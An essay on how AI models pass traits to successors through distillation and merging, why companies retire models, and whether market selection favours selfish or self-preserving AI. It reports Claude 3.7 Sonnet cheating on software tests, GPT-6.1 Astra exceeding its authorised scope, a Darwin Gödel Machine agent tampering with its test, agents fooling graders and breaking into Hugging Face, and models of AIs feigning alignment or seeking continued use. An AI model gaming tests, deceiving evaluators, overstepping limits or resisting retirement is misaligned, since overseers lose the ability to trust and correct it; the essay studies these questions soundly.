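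Related models had more similar labels than unrelated ones, but models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than they resembled the parent. If each developer changed the parent at random, these sibling models would differ by two sets of changes and so be less like each other than like the parent. Developers evidently tend to make the same changes. Some of the similarity may come from software that fills in the same labels for everyone.

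Licences changed in 15 percent of about 320,000 cases where one model was derived from another, mostly from restrictive licences, such as Google's for its Gemma models, to permissive ones that drop the limits on use. Some of these changes may have breached the parent's terms. A parent's description was on average about twice as long as its child's, and about 30 percent of derived models had descriptions containing phrases such as "automatically generated". The languages listed for derived models also narrowed towards English alone.

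The original model's developers therefore have little control over its descendants, and the warnings and conditions they wrote are among the first things to disappear. But Laufer and colleagues studied labels and descriptions, not behaviour. A model listed as English-only may still answer in French, and a fine-tuned model may flatter users as its parent did.

### Learning from another model's answers

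In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate a usually more capable one, the teacher. The student can learn from the teacher's written answers or from the probabilities it gives to each possible next token. A company might distil its own models, or a competitor's without permission. Anthropic warns that unauthorised distillation can copy advanced abilities without equally strong safeguards. For example, a student trained only on a teacher's programming answers gets no examples of the teacher refusing to help with a weapon. Anthropic says it has cut the rate of unauthorised distillation by more than 90 percent, in a notice on the page for *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

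Distillation can also pass on traits that nobody meant to copy. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes their experiment. Cloud's team told a teacher model that it loved cats, for example, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything other than numbers and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often said cats, although its training data never mentioned them.

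Cloud and colleagues concluded that the student and teacher must start from the same model. A simplified calculation shows why this helps. Let d be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J record how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J · d. If the student takes a gradient step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by η · Jᵀ · J · d, where Jᵀ is J with rows and columns swapped. Multiplying this change by the teacher's change gives

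(student's change) · d = η · |J · d|² ≥ 0

The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, even when the outputs are only numbers. This doesn't guarantee that the student acquires the love of cats, because the step may carry over some other part of d. If the student started from different weights, it would have a different J, and the calculation would no longer apply.

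In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested the condition on small models. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table shows how many students became more likely than any control student to name the teacher's animal, and the median gain in probability among those students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain, in percentage points |
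|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

In each row, far more students beat every control than chance would explain. Transfer therefore does not strictly require a shared starting point, but it is usually much weaker without one.

Part of the signal lies in how often the teacher writes each number. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, 40 to 92 percent of the effect remained in one family of models and 5 to 36 percent in another. A filter that looks for mentions of cats cannot detect such a signal.

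Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Nief and colleagues call the effect a fragile artefact of low-rank adapters, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when all the weights were trained. It also depended on the system prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers when it had the same prompt as in training, but in only 12.9 percent when the prompt was empty, close to the untrained model's 8.9 percent.

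Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, also found a large difference between adapter training and full fine-tuning. After training on 25,800 number sequences, a student with the smallest adapter named cats as its favourite animal 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a fully fine-tuned student. But more distinct examples strengthened the effect, and full fine-tuning also produced it when given far more data. Tang and colleagues also saw it in a small model with full fine-tuning. A company that trains on a very large amount of model-written text therefore can't rely on full fine-tuning to prevent it.

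Useful skills can pass from one model to another in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model trained to count letters answered 97.6 percent of letter-counting questions correctly. A student with the same base model learned from the teacher's answers to 11,000 ordinary instructions and reached 59.8 percent in the best set-up. The gain was about half as large in the first set-up, where a control student trained on an ordinary model's answers stayed at 26.6 percent. A student with a different base model did not improve.

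Zhao and Zhong (2026) found in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* that students sometimes develop a preference similar to the teacher's instead of the same one.

These experiments suggest that a company's own later models are more likely to pick up hidden traits from its current model than competitors' models are, because they more often share a base with it. A competitor's model with a different base mostly copies what is visible in the answers. Ordinary prose can pass a preference from one model to an unrelated one, but Feng and colleagues report that readers can often find traces of the preference in such text, unlike in lists of numbers.

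### What repeated copying loses

If each generation learns only from the previous one's answers, rare behaviours disappear by chance. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, treats this like the loss of rare surnames in a small village. In the simplest version of the model, each new generation copies a sample of the previous generation's knowledge, plus m real examples. If the real examples are a small minority, the share of the original diversity that survives in the long run is about

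2m/(2m + 1)

Diversity here means the chance that two randomly drawn items differ. One real example per generation preserves two-thirds of it and ten preserve 95 percent, regardless of the number of model-written examples. Preserving a particular rare skill takes many more real examples. If the skill appears in one in every 10,000 real examples, a batch of 10,000 has only a 63 percent chance of including it.

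The formula assumes exact copying, but real networks also introduce errors when they copy. Gilestro trained an image generator on handwritten digits of thirty kinds, then trained each new generator on images from the previous one. After fifteen generations, only one kind was left. When about 10 percent of each generation's training images were real, all thirty kinds remained. Similarly, if a developer trains successors on a popular assistant's answers, they could keep the assistant's usual manner but lose how it behaved in unusual conversations. Few users would notice the loss before the old model was gone.

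### Merging models

Developers can combine two or more models by averaging their weights. The models usually come from the same base model, so that corresponding weights have similar functions. Gilestro trained three specialist models from one base model, one each for list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic. The merged model scored 0.65 across all three subjects, compared with 0.59 for the best specialist. With a larger base model, the merged model scored 0.87 and the best specialist scored 0.81.

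On harder tasks, the merged model scored 0.41, the same as the best specialist. Sending each question to the specialist trained for it gave a score of 0.50. Averaging reduces each specialist's changes to a third of their original strength, which matters more when the base model can't do the task by itself.

In another experiment, three lineages each learned a new skill in every generation. When they also had to merge every generation, their accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.27 by the sixth, while lineages that never merged reached 0.80. Letting lineages reject a merge if the unmerged model scored higher prevented this drop, and they reached 0.79, but stopping all merges after the second generation worked equally well.

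Merges failed most often when the parents had learned different answers to the same kind of question, such as "yes" or "no" in one model and "1" or "2" in the other. How often the parents disagreed predicted the damage moderately well, but the distance between their weights did not. Gilestro tested conventions with right and wrong answers, so it remains unclear whether merging a blunt model with a flattering one would give a moderate model or an inconsistent one.

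### Why companies retire models

A model that people like still costs money to run. According to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to their number. In an email that a user posted as *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI said it planned to shut down older models in 2026 to improve reliability and make choosing a model simpler.

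Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. Its *Model deprecations* page shows about six months' notice for Claude Opus 3 but only 60 days for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic plans to retire on 22 January 2027. According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI may give as little as two weeks' notice for preview versions, and less than its usual notice if a model raises safety or legal concerns.

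Most retirements appear to follow a timetable. For most of its current models, Anthropic gives an earliest retirement date one year after release. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which customers had criticised for cheating on software tests, stayed in service for about a year, and so did the later, more capable Claude Opus 4.1. Under such a timetable, a model can't stay in service for long just by being better than its contemporaries. A model's success has lasting effects mainly through what the developer reuses in later models.

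A company can retire a model without deleting its weights. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and record any preferences it expresses, but did not commit to acting on them. OpenAI says some developers may be able to pay for continued access after a shutdown date, which would require OpenAI to keep the weights.

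A stored model has no users, but its developer can restore it or use it in training. In Gilestro's experiment, merging with an ancestor from three generations earlier scored 0.66, far better than the 0.27 from merging with a contemporary. The ancestor shared the lineage's conventions and lacked only its recent skills.

Anthropic has made one exception to full retirement. It retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its app, and to developers on request. Anthropic explained that many users and researchers loved the model's character, which it described as sensitive, playful and prone to philosophical monologues. The model stayed in use because of those traits, even though newer models were more capable. Anthropic has not promised to do the same for other models.

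### GPT-4o's return and second withdrawal

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after protests. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers needed more time to move work, such as developing creative ideas, to another model. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that some people had also grown attached to the model.

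On 13 February 2026 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again. Business customers could still use it in their custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Users' attachment to the model therefore kept it in ChatGPT for about six more months, and OpenAI attributes its return to their feedback.

OpenAI justified the second withdrawal partly by saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That percentage can make the remaining demand look smaller than it was. OpenAI had earlier estimated that 560,000 people were 0.07 percent of its users, which implies about 800 million users, so 0.1 percent would be about 800,000 people. Free users also could not choose GPT-4o after August. If the percentage covers all users and 5 percent of them paid, about 2 percent of those who could choose the model did so on a given day. That is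 still a small minority, and serving the model required computers that OpenAI could use for newer ones.

VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports one critic's view that the protests were a sign of the problem, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. This may be true of some users, but people also object when they lose a tool that suits their work, so we cannot tell from the protests alone whether users had an unhealthy attachment or a reasonable preference.

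It is less clear whether GPT-4o's traits passed to its successors. Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026) reports that OpenAI also cited improvements in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 as a reason for the withdrawal. OpenAI had studied how people used GPT-4o, so these improvements probably included qualities that GPT-4o's users had missed in GPT-5. However, OpenAI assessed the improvements itself, and a company that wants to retire a model has a reason to say its replacement is as good.

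If the newer models became warmer, they did not necessarily inherit the warmth from GPT-4o. GPT-5, which came in between, was colder. OpenAI could have read the complaints and trained the next models to be friendlier without using GPT-4o's weights or answers. The traits that return this way are ones users can describe, such as encouragement, because few people will ask for a habit they never noticed.

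GPT-4o could also have influenced its successors less visibly. OpenAI has used existing models to write example answers, and if GPT-4o wrote some for a successor with the same base model, those answers could have passed on hidden preferences. Successors could also have inherited traits through the training recipe, if OpenAI kept rewarding the answers that users prefer. Asking GPT-4o and its successors the same questions would show how alike they are. To find out why, OpenAI would have to train a successor without GPT-4o's answers and compare the results.

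### The plan to retire GPT-5.6

In November 2026 OpenAI gave a month's notice that it would remove GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT on 23 December. Users protested, as they had with GPT-4o, and Infobae's *ChatGPT se renueva* (2026) describes hundreds of posts asking OpenAI to keep the model. Some users complained that GPT-6 condenses texts too much and loses nuance, while others found GPT-5.6 more reliable for cybersecurity. Most of these complaints are about the quality of work, which suggests that a model doesn't need an unusually flattering personality for users to campaign to keep it.

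OpenAI has also changed its reason, from low use when it withdrew GPT-4o to age for GPT-5.6, which is now two generations old. Even a popular model can reach that age. Subscribers will keep some choice because GPT-6 remains available alongside the new GPT-6.2, according to Mynavi News' *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場* (2026).

In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-6.2 followed complex instructions 78.1 percent of the time, up from 62.5 percent for GPT-6, and its score for understanding images rose from 47.4 to 71.7 percent. These figures don't show whether the complaints are justified, because they compare the new model with GPT-6 instead of GPT-5.6 and don't measure nuance in writing. A few hundred posts also can't show how many users share the complaints. To find out, OpenAI could have users compare texts by GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.2 without knowing which model wrote which. This would be easiest before 23 December,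 while people still use both.

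## Whether market selection favours selfish AI

Companies retire even popular models, but build their replacements from what worked in the old ones. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that this process is a form of natural selection and will tend to favour AI systems that spread at humans' expense. If he is right, the most widely used systems could become selfish even though many developers try to prevent it.

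### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three, because developers make many different models, reuse parts of them and copy the ones that succeed. Neither the conditions nor the Price equation requires genes. Hendrycks gives web browsers as an example. Chrome attracted users with features such as tabs and pop-up blocking, and Microsoft eventually replaced Internet Explorer with a browser based on the same technology as Chrome.

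He then argues that competition makes humans less able to direct this process. Companies will hand more decisions to AI because it is cheaper and faster than people, and will drop human checks after months without a mistake. Those that keep the checks will lose ground to those that don't. Eventually AI systems will design their own successors, and humans will have less influence over what the successors are like.

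Hendrycks argues that competition already erodes safety. His evidence is the move from programs such as Deep Blue, the 1997 chess computer whose rules people could inspect, to deep learning systems that even their makers don't fully understand. Developers did give up transparency for performance in that move, but this isn't evidence that they stopped choosing which systems to keep.

The next step is that selection favours selfish traits. If one company tells its AI agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught, the second agent has more options and will sometimes earn more. A company cutting costs will also switch off an agent that does one separate task more readily than one its whole business depends on. These differences can affect which agents stay in use even if none of them wants to survive.

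Hendrycks doubts that the mechanisms that make animals cooperate would protect humans from AI. Animals often help those who help them in return, but AI systems would gain little from helping humans who had nothing to offer. Animals also help their relatives, which spreads the genes they share. Humans are more closely related to cows than to AI, so this mechanism would lead AI systems to favour one another. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, and that careful developers cannot prevent this on their own because less careful ones will outcompete them. He thinks that better training incentives, internal constraints on AI systems and regulation could counteract this.

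### What "selfish" means

Hendrycks calls a system selfish if its behaviour helps spread its own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument, describes selfish traits as those that expand AI's influence at humans' expense. An AI that helps develop more intelligent but less understandable models is selfish in this sense, because it reduces human control. Hendrycks also says an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly.

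This definition is so broad that Hendrycks's conclusion could be true without a catastrophe. A translation program that replaces human translators spreads at their expense, but it doesn't resist being switched off. The disaster he fears requires systems that deceive people, seek power and resist shutdown. Evidence that the market favours programs that replace workers doesn't show that it favours those traits.

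### The comparison with domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich agree that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions, but argue that these are only a minimum and that a process can meet them without producing selfish creatures. They use a framework by Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. The table compares typical natural selection with AI development on some of these dimensions.

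| Dimension | Typical natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Copying errors and mixing of genes | Unclear; designers may introduce most changes deliberately |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many sources, including competitors |
| Direction | Blind | Designers partly foresee the effects of changes |

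Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection weakens when developers borrow freely from one another, because separate lines of descent become mixed. This is debatable, since Dalla Riva's theory of selection among lineages suggests that such borrowing may simply speed up selection, and bacteria that exchange genes can spread antibiotic resistance faster.

The most important difference is whether people direct the selection. Wolves have to survive cold, hunger and rivals, whereas breeders choose which dogs reproduce. A dog that bites its owner may leave no descendants, however strong it is. Boudry and Friederich think AI systems are like dogs in this respect, because developers select them for traits such as obedience. Fierce competition between companies doesn't necessarily change this. For example, two kennels competing to sell to families with children would probably breed gentler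 dogs.

This protects people only if whoever directs the process shares their goals. Boudry and Friederich note that self-improving AI systems might eventually take over that role from human engineers. Such a system could plan its successors with great foresight and still make them worse for humans, so foresight alone doesn't answer Hendrycks's concern about AI designing AI.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks on one point: if advanced AI systems "go feral", meaning they reproduce without human supervision, selection would favour those that resist shutdown, and this could be very dangerous. Boudry finds this route to selfish AI more credible than the idea that intelligence by itself brings a drive to survive. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he calls Darwinian selection a proven mechanism for producing selfish and aggressive creatures.

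### Traits that breeders did not intend

Breeders also select for traits they never wanted. People who bred dogs for flat faces produced dogs that struggle to breathe. OpenAI chose a version of GPT-4o that trial users liked, and the released model was overly flattering. Under the best-of-N formula, choosing by one measure also shifts any trait correlated with it. Human direction can therefore protect people only from traits that somebody notices and is willing to reject.

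In 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, two biologists and an AI researcher, argued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that the comparison with domestication is too reassuring. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes their objections and replies to them. Both sides distinguish breeding, in which humans control reproduction, from evolution in an open environment without that control. Müller and his colleagues think current AI research is moving towards the second.

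Their main objection is that breeders chose animals for traits such as the taste of their milk, which did not make the animals harder to control. Developers choose AI systems for intelligence, and humans control animals through superior intelligence. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves in a game, whereas an AI agent may be able to send messages, run software and spend money.

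GPT-6.1 Astra is a closer comparison. It was persistent at difficult tasks, which customers want, but it also failed to stay within its authorised scope. Müller and his colleagues would expect the two to occur together. OpenAI then withheld the model, as Boudry would expect a breeder to do.

Müller and his colleagues also object that no single breeder is in charge. Anyone can copy and modify an open model, a social media platform may choose models that hold people's attention, and criminals may choose models good at attacks. Boudry answers that thousands of independent breeders produced the many kinds of dogs and crops, and that the differing wishes of the people who select AI systems make it less likely that all of those systems will become selfish. He compares an AI chosen for its addictiveness to a cigarette, whose harm comes from a company's pursuit of profit and not from blind evolution.

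That may be the right way to classify the process, but deliberately designed products can still harm people, as cigarettes do. People with different aims can also favour the same side effect. For example, a game company, an advertiser and a political campaign might all choose the model that people find hardest to stop talking to.

The two sides also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents modify their own code. Müller and his colleagues see it as a step towards open evolution. Boudry points out that humans chose the coding tests that decide which agents have descendants. However, one descendant tampered with its test, which shows that humans can set the test and still get a trait they don't want.

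Boudry argues that deception currently makes a model less likely to spread, because developers retrain models they catch deceiving people. Retraining works only against deception that developers detect, so it could also favour models that deceive more skilfully.

Both sides expect that imperfect attempts to destroy feral AI will favour the systems hardest to destroy, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry thinks AI will probably go feral at some point, but expects a continuing contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a true catastrophe. This record is limited evidence because few computer viruses evolve by themselves. Boudry and Friederich themselves classify most of them as only marginally Darwinian, since they copy themselves without mutating.

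### When helping humans helps an AI lineage spread

In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat humans kindly because they would depend on them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine when natural selection would produce this kindness.

The individuals in this model are AI instances, each a copy of an AI model running on a fixed amount of computing power. In each generation, or cycle of training and deployment, an instance either uses all its resources to produce more instances (the self-directed action) or spends a fraction c of them on a service to humans and produces fewer (the aligned action). Instances in the same lineage inherit the same probability of taking the aligned action.

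Occasionally a failure, such as a fault in shared weights or an energy shortage, affects every instance at once. The instances then reproduce only if humans restore them or they can restore themselves.

Depending on humans is not enough to make AI systems helpful, because serving humans gives a lineage no advantage over others if all lineages share the benefits. Suppose the service makes people richer, so that they can restore twice as many instances, but they restore aligned and self-directed ones equally often. Both kinds gain equally, but only the aligned instances give up some growth to provide the service. Lo and Zhao give an example in which this reduces an aligned lineage's growth by 5 percent per AI generation, and there are 50 AI generations in one human generation. If shared failures are rare, a fully aligned lineage shrinks relative to a self-directed one to 0.95^50, or about 8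 percent, of its original relative size within one human generation.

The result changes if humans mainly restore the instances that served them. In another of Lo and Zhao's examples, c is 10 percent and a shared failure occurs in 5 percent of generations. In an ordinary generation, a self-directed instance produces 2 new instances and an aligned one produces 1.8. After a failure, humans restore every aligned instance and no self-directed ones. The table shows how fast lineages grow at different aligned shares. The last column is the average natural logarithm of the growth factor, 0.95 · ln(ordinary) + 0.05 · ln(failure).

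| Aligned share | Growth factor, ordinary generation | Growth factor, shared failure | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0 | dies out at the first failure |
| 0.1 | 1.98 | 0.1 | 0.534 |
| 0.5 | 1.90 | 0.5 | 0.575 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 1 | 0.558 |

The half-aligned lineage grows fastest. Over 100 generations, it would typically grow about five times as much as the fully aligned one. Serving humans slightly slows growth in ordinary generations but prevents large losses in bad ones. This effect doesn't require AI systems to care about people or to plan for a failure.

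### How accurate and how necessary human help must be

Let p be the probability of a shared failure and s the probability that humans restore an aligned instance. They restore a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. Let k be the AI systems' ability to restore themselves, divided by humans' ability to restore them. If s is greater than 1/2, the aligned share that selection favours is

p/c − (1 − p) · (1 − s + k)/(2s − 1)

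A result below 0 counts as 0, and a result above 1 counts as 1. If p is 2 percent and c is 10 percent, selection favours an aligned share of 0.2 at most, even with perfect targeting and no self-restoration. When s falls to 95 percent, the favoured share drops to about 0.15. It reaches zero when s is about 85.5 percent, because self-directed instances then receive too much of the help.

Self-restoration also has a threshold in this example. Once AI systems can do about a fifth as much to restore themselves as humans can (k ≈ 0.20), selection favours no alignment at all, however accurately humans choose which instances to restore. Hendrycks expects reciprocity to fail when AI systems no longer need humans, but in Lo and Zhao's model it can fail much earlier.

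AI systems could reach that threshold by investing in their own repair, or by becoming so numerous that each one receives less human help. People could also target their help less carefully, because it takes effort to find out which systems deserve restoration, and people who don't make that effort may get the same benefits.

Humans can also reward aligned instances in ordinary generations, which is more like customers paying for a service than rescue after a disaster is. If alignment lowers an instance's output by 10 percent and humans judge alignment correctly 95 percent of the time, a reward of about 11 percent of normal output is enough to make full alignment the best strategy. Such accuracy is difficult to achieve because customers may reward what feels like service instead of what benefits them, as Cheng and colleagues' experiments on flattering advice suggest.

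Selection could also favour some alignment but too little for humans to thrive. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of assumptions, including how much alignment is needed to keep the human population from eventually shrinking. Selection favoured at least that much alignment in 2.4 percent of the combinations, which rose to 36.4 percent with an ordinary reward of 20 percent. They chose the ranges of the assumptions for illustration, so these percentages are not probabilities that humanity will survive.

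The model also assumes that instances of a lineage act independently, so that some can be aligned while others are not, but copies of the same AI system may act alike. Lo and Zhao show that a lineage whose instances all take the same action cannot spread its risk by having only some of them aligned. With failures in 2 percent of generations, a cost of 10 percent and perfect targeting, such a lineage does better without alignment once k exceeds about 0.006, compared with 0.20 for independent instances. The case for helpful AI is therefore much weaker if copies behave alike.

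### When strong penalties favour pretence

Humans can also limit the spread of systems they judge to be self-directed, for example by refusing to deploy them. Lo and Zhao compare four types of AI under such a penalty, this time without shared failures or rewards. The self-directed type risks being caught. The compliant type gives up 10 percent of its growth to serve humans. The display type remains self-directed but gives up 15 percent to appear aligned, and the escape type gives up 20 percent to spread outside human control. The evaluator misjudges 10 percent of self-directed and compliant instances, but the display type always passes.

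The table shows how fast each type grows relative to a self-directed type with no penalty. Under a 30 percent penalty, an instance judged to be self-directed loses 30 percent of its offspring.

| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30 percent | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90 percent | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

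Compliance grows fastest only when the penalty is between about 12.3 and 55.6 percent. Below that range, the penalty is too weak to outweigh what instances lose by serving humans. Above it, the penalty does so much harm to compliant instances that the evaluator misjudges that pretending to comply becomes the better strategy.

A more accurate evaluator can remove the upper limit. If the error rate in this example is 5 percent instead of 10, compliance beats pretence even at the maximum penalty. But if pretence cost only 8 percent, it would always beat compliance, which costs 10 percent, so making pretence difficult matters at least as much as making the penalty severe.

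Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 test at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents spent much of their effort trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them. About 700 helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. This shows that current agents sometimes try to get around an evaluation, but not that doing so helps a lineage spread, which would depend on what developers did with the agents afterwards.

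### Users who copy one another's assistants

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated what happens when users themselves select which AI systems to use. They consider assistants that share a limited online service. Each assistant can get more for its own user by sending more requests, but if they all do this, the service slows down for everyone.

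The researchers asked three small commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, to write strategies for games with this kind of conflict. They told each model to be either selfish or collective, using four synonyms for each attitude. The models described each strategy in words and then turned it into a program. This produced 9,216 programs, which could play many games without further calls to the models.

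In the public goods game, each player either keeps one point or contributes it to a pool, which the game doubles and shares equally. Contributing a point returns half a point to the player in a group of 4, but only about 0.03 points in a group of 64. In the collective risk game, everyone benefits if at least half of the players contribute. In the common resource game, players who harvest heavily gain more at first but can destroy the stock everyone depends on.

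The simulation had 512 users, each with one model and one attitude. After four games, each user compared results with another user chosen at random and might copy that user's model and attitude. The chance of copying was 50 percent if the other user's payoff was equal and about 55 percent if it was 0.2 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1. Occasional random changes kept every combination of model and attitude possible. The simulation ran for 2,000 generations, 100 times for each game and group size, and the results are averages over the last 100 generations. In the table, 0 percent welfare is the lowest possible total payoff and 100 percent is the highest.

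| Game | Selfish users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Selfish users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 60% | 65% | 89% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 82% | 57% | 91% | 23% |
| Common resource | 44% | 91% | 81% | 15% |

In large groups, selfish assistants took over in all three games and most of the possible welfare was lost. Small groups did better, probably because some consisted entirely of collective assistants and earned enough for others to copy them. If half of all users choose a collective assistant, a random group of 4 is entirely collective one time in 16, while a random group of 64 almost never is.

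The result weakens Boudry's argument that many independent breeders make selfish AI less likely. These users began with different preferences and chose separately, yet they ended up with similar assistants because selfishness benefited each of them in the same way. But the assistants were selfish on behalf of their users, as instructed. They did not deceive their users or resist replacement, so the study is not evidence of selection for AI that escapes human control.

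Willis and colleagues also assumed that users choose whom to copy only by their results, but real users may stay loyal to a brand or find switching too much trouble. The games allowed only two actions, and the players were anonymous and could not communicate, which removes many of the ways people punish selfishness. The exact results depended on how strongly users favoured better payoffs, although large groups remained riskier. The study shows the effects that copying successful users can have, but not how often they occur in the market.

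### The premise in dispute

The disagreement is mainly about whether competition weakens human direction of AI development. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions and that selection without human supervision could produce dangerous, selfish AI, but they deny that competition between companies amounts to such selection. Hendrycks thinks competition will increasingly produce such selection, and Müller and his colleagues think AI development is getting dangerously close to it.

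The evidence supports a narrower version of Hendrycks's premise. Humans still decide which models to release and use, so current market selection involves human judgment. But they can favour a harmful trait when they don't notice it, or when they benefit from it and it harms others. Showing that the market is producing the kind of AI Hendrycks fears most would require evidence that systems that evade human control are spreading because they evade it.

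## Whether models come to pursue their own continued use

A model can stay in use for years without wanting anything, just as a translation program can replace human translators without wanting to. Companies and users clearly favour some behaviour that keeps a model in service, but this does not by itself show that models come to behave that way in order to be kept.

Suppose a chatbot ends most answers by offering to help with the next step, users return more often, and the company keeps it. The chatbot may make the offer out of habit, learned because raters liked it, or it may have a motive, such as expecting returning users to protect it from retirement. Having a motive here means tending to choose actions for their expected effect on some outcome, which does not require consciousness. If the company announced that it would retire any chatbot that made such offers, a chatbot acting from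 habit would continue, but one trying to avoid retirement would stop.

### The inference from behaviour to motive

Training and release decisions mostly select models by their behaviour, and several motives, including a wish to be selected, can produce the same behaviour. Training might produce that wish if it is simple and works in many situations.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), an essay on an AI safety forum, works through this argument for a coding assistant. It compares motives by how well the resulting behaviour gets them selected and by how likely training was to produce them. Several motives could earn the highest reward in training, but they would lead to different behaviour in what the essay calls an honest test, in which developers credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful or unproductive.

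| What drives the assistant | Ordinary training | Honest test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | High reward | Takes the offer, although developers will then train the tendency away |
| Staying in use | High reward | Declines, to protect its chance of release |
| A long-term goal that requires it to be in use | High reward | Usually declines, for the same reason |
| A collection of narrow habits | High reward | Depends on which habits apply |

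A model that wants to stay in use would decline the offer, and so would an assistant that simply follows its developer's intentions. A company that rejects every model that accepts therefore removes those that pursue reward, but not those that want to stay in use. According to the essay, models that want to stay in use are less likely to fail a developer's inspection, because failing would prevent their release.

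This shows that release tests can preserve such a motive, but not that the motive already existed. By the odds form of Bayes' rule, selection only multiplies a motive's earlier odds by its relative success. If a wish to stay in use is a thousand times less likely than an ordinary habit, and both do equally well, the odds remain 1 to 1,000 after any amount of selection. If the wish has a slight advantage that multiplies its odds by 1.01 in each round, the odds rise to only about 1 to 900 after ten rounds, but to about 21 to 1 after 1,000. A few release decisions could hardly spread a rare motive with so small an advantage, but a long training run might.

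The essay suggests that a model that pursues selection may have an advantage on unfamiliar tasks because it can work out what will score well, whereas a narrow habit is no guide there. Varied training could therefore strengthen the general motive. However, habits are faster because they need no reasoning about selection, and the motives developers intend may be easier to learn because developers describe them so often. Today's models also keep much of their behaviour from pretraining. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges an important omission, which is that an AI system may change its motives by reflecting on them.

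### Goals that training did not specify

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for. People designed bottle caps to keep water in bottles, but a bottle cap pursues no goal. A trained network might likewise be a set of useful rules that works without pursuing a goal. Or it might search among possible actions for those that best serve some objective, which could differ from the one used in training.

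An agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red may learn to seek red things instead. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet some people who understand this decide not to have children. Strong selection for an outcome can therefore produce a capable agent that doesn't pursue that outcome.

Hubinger and colleagues also describe how a model could value continued use as a means to something else. In their example, a robot spends two rounds in training and three in use. Training rewards it for going to corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. If it goes to B in the first round, training changes its objective, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training rounds, it keeps its objective and can reach B in all three rounds of use.

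The example assumes the developer will definitely use the robot. If the chance of this is r, pretending brings 3r visits to B on average, so it leads to more visits only if r is above one third. The robot benefits from being used only because its goal is to reach B.

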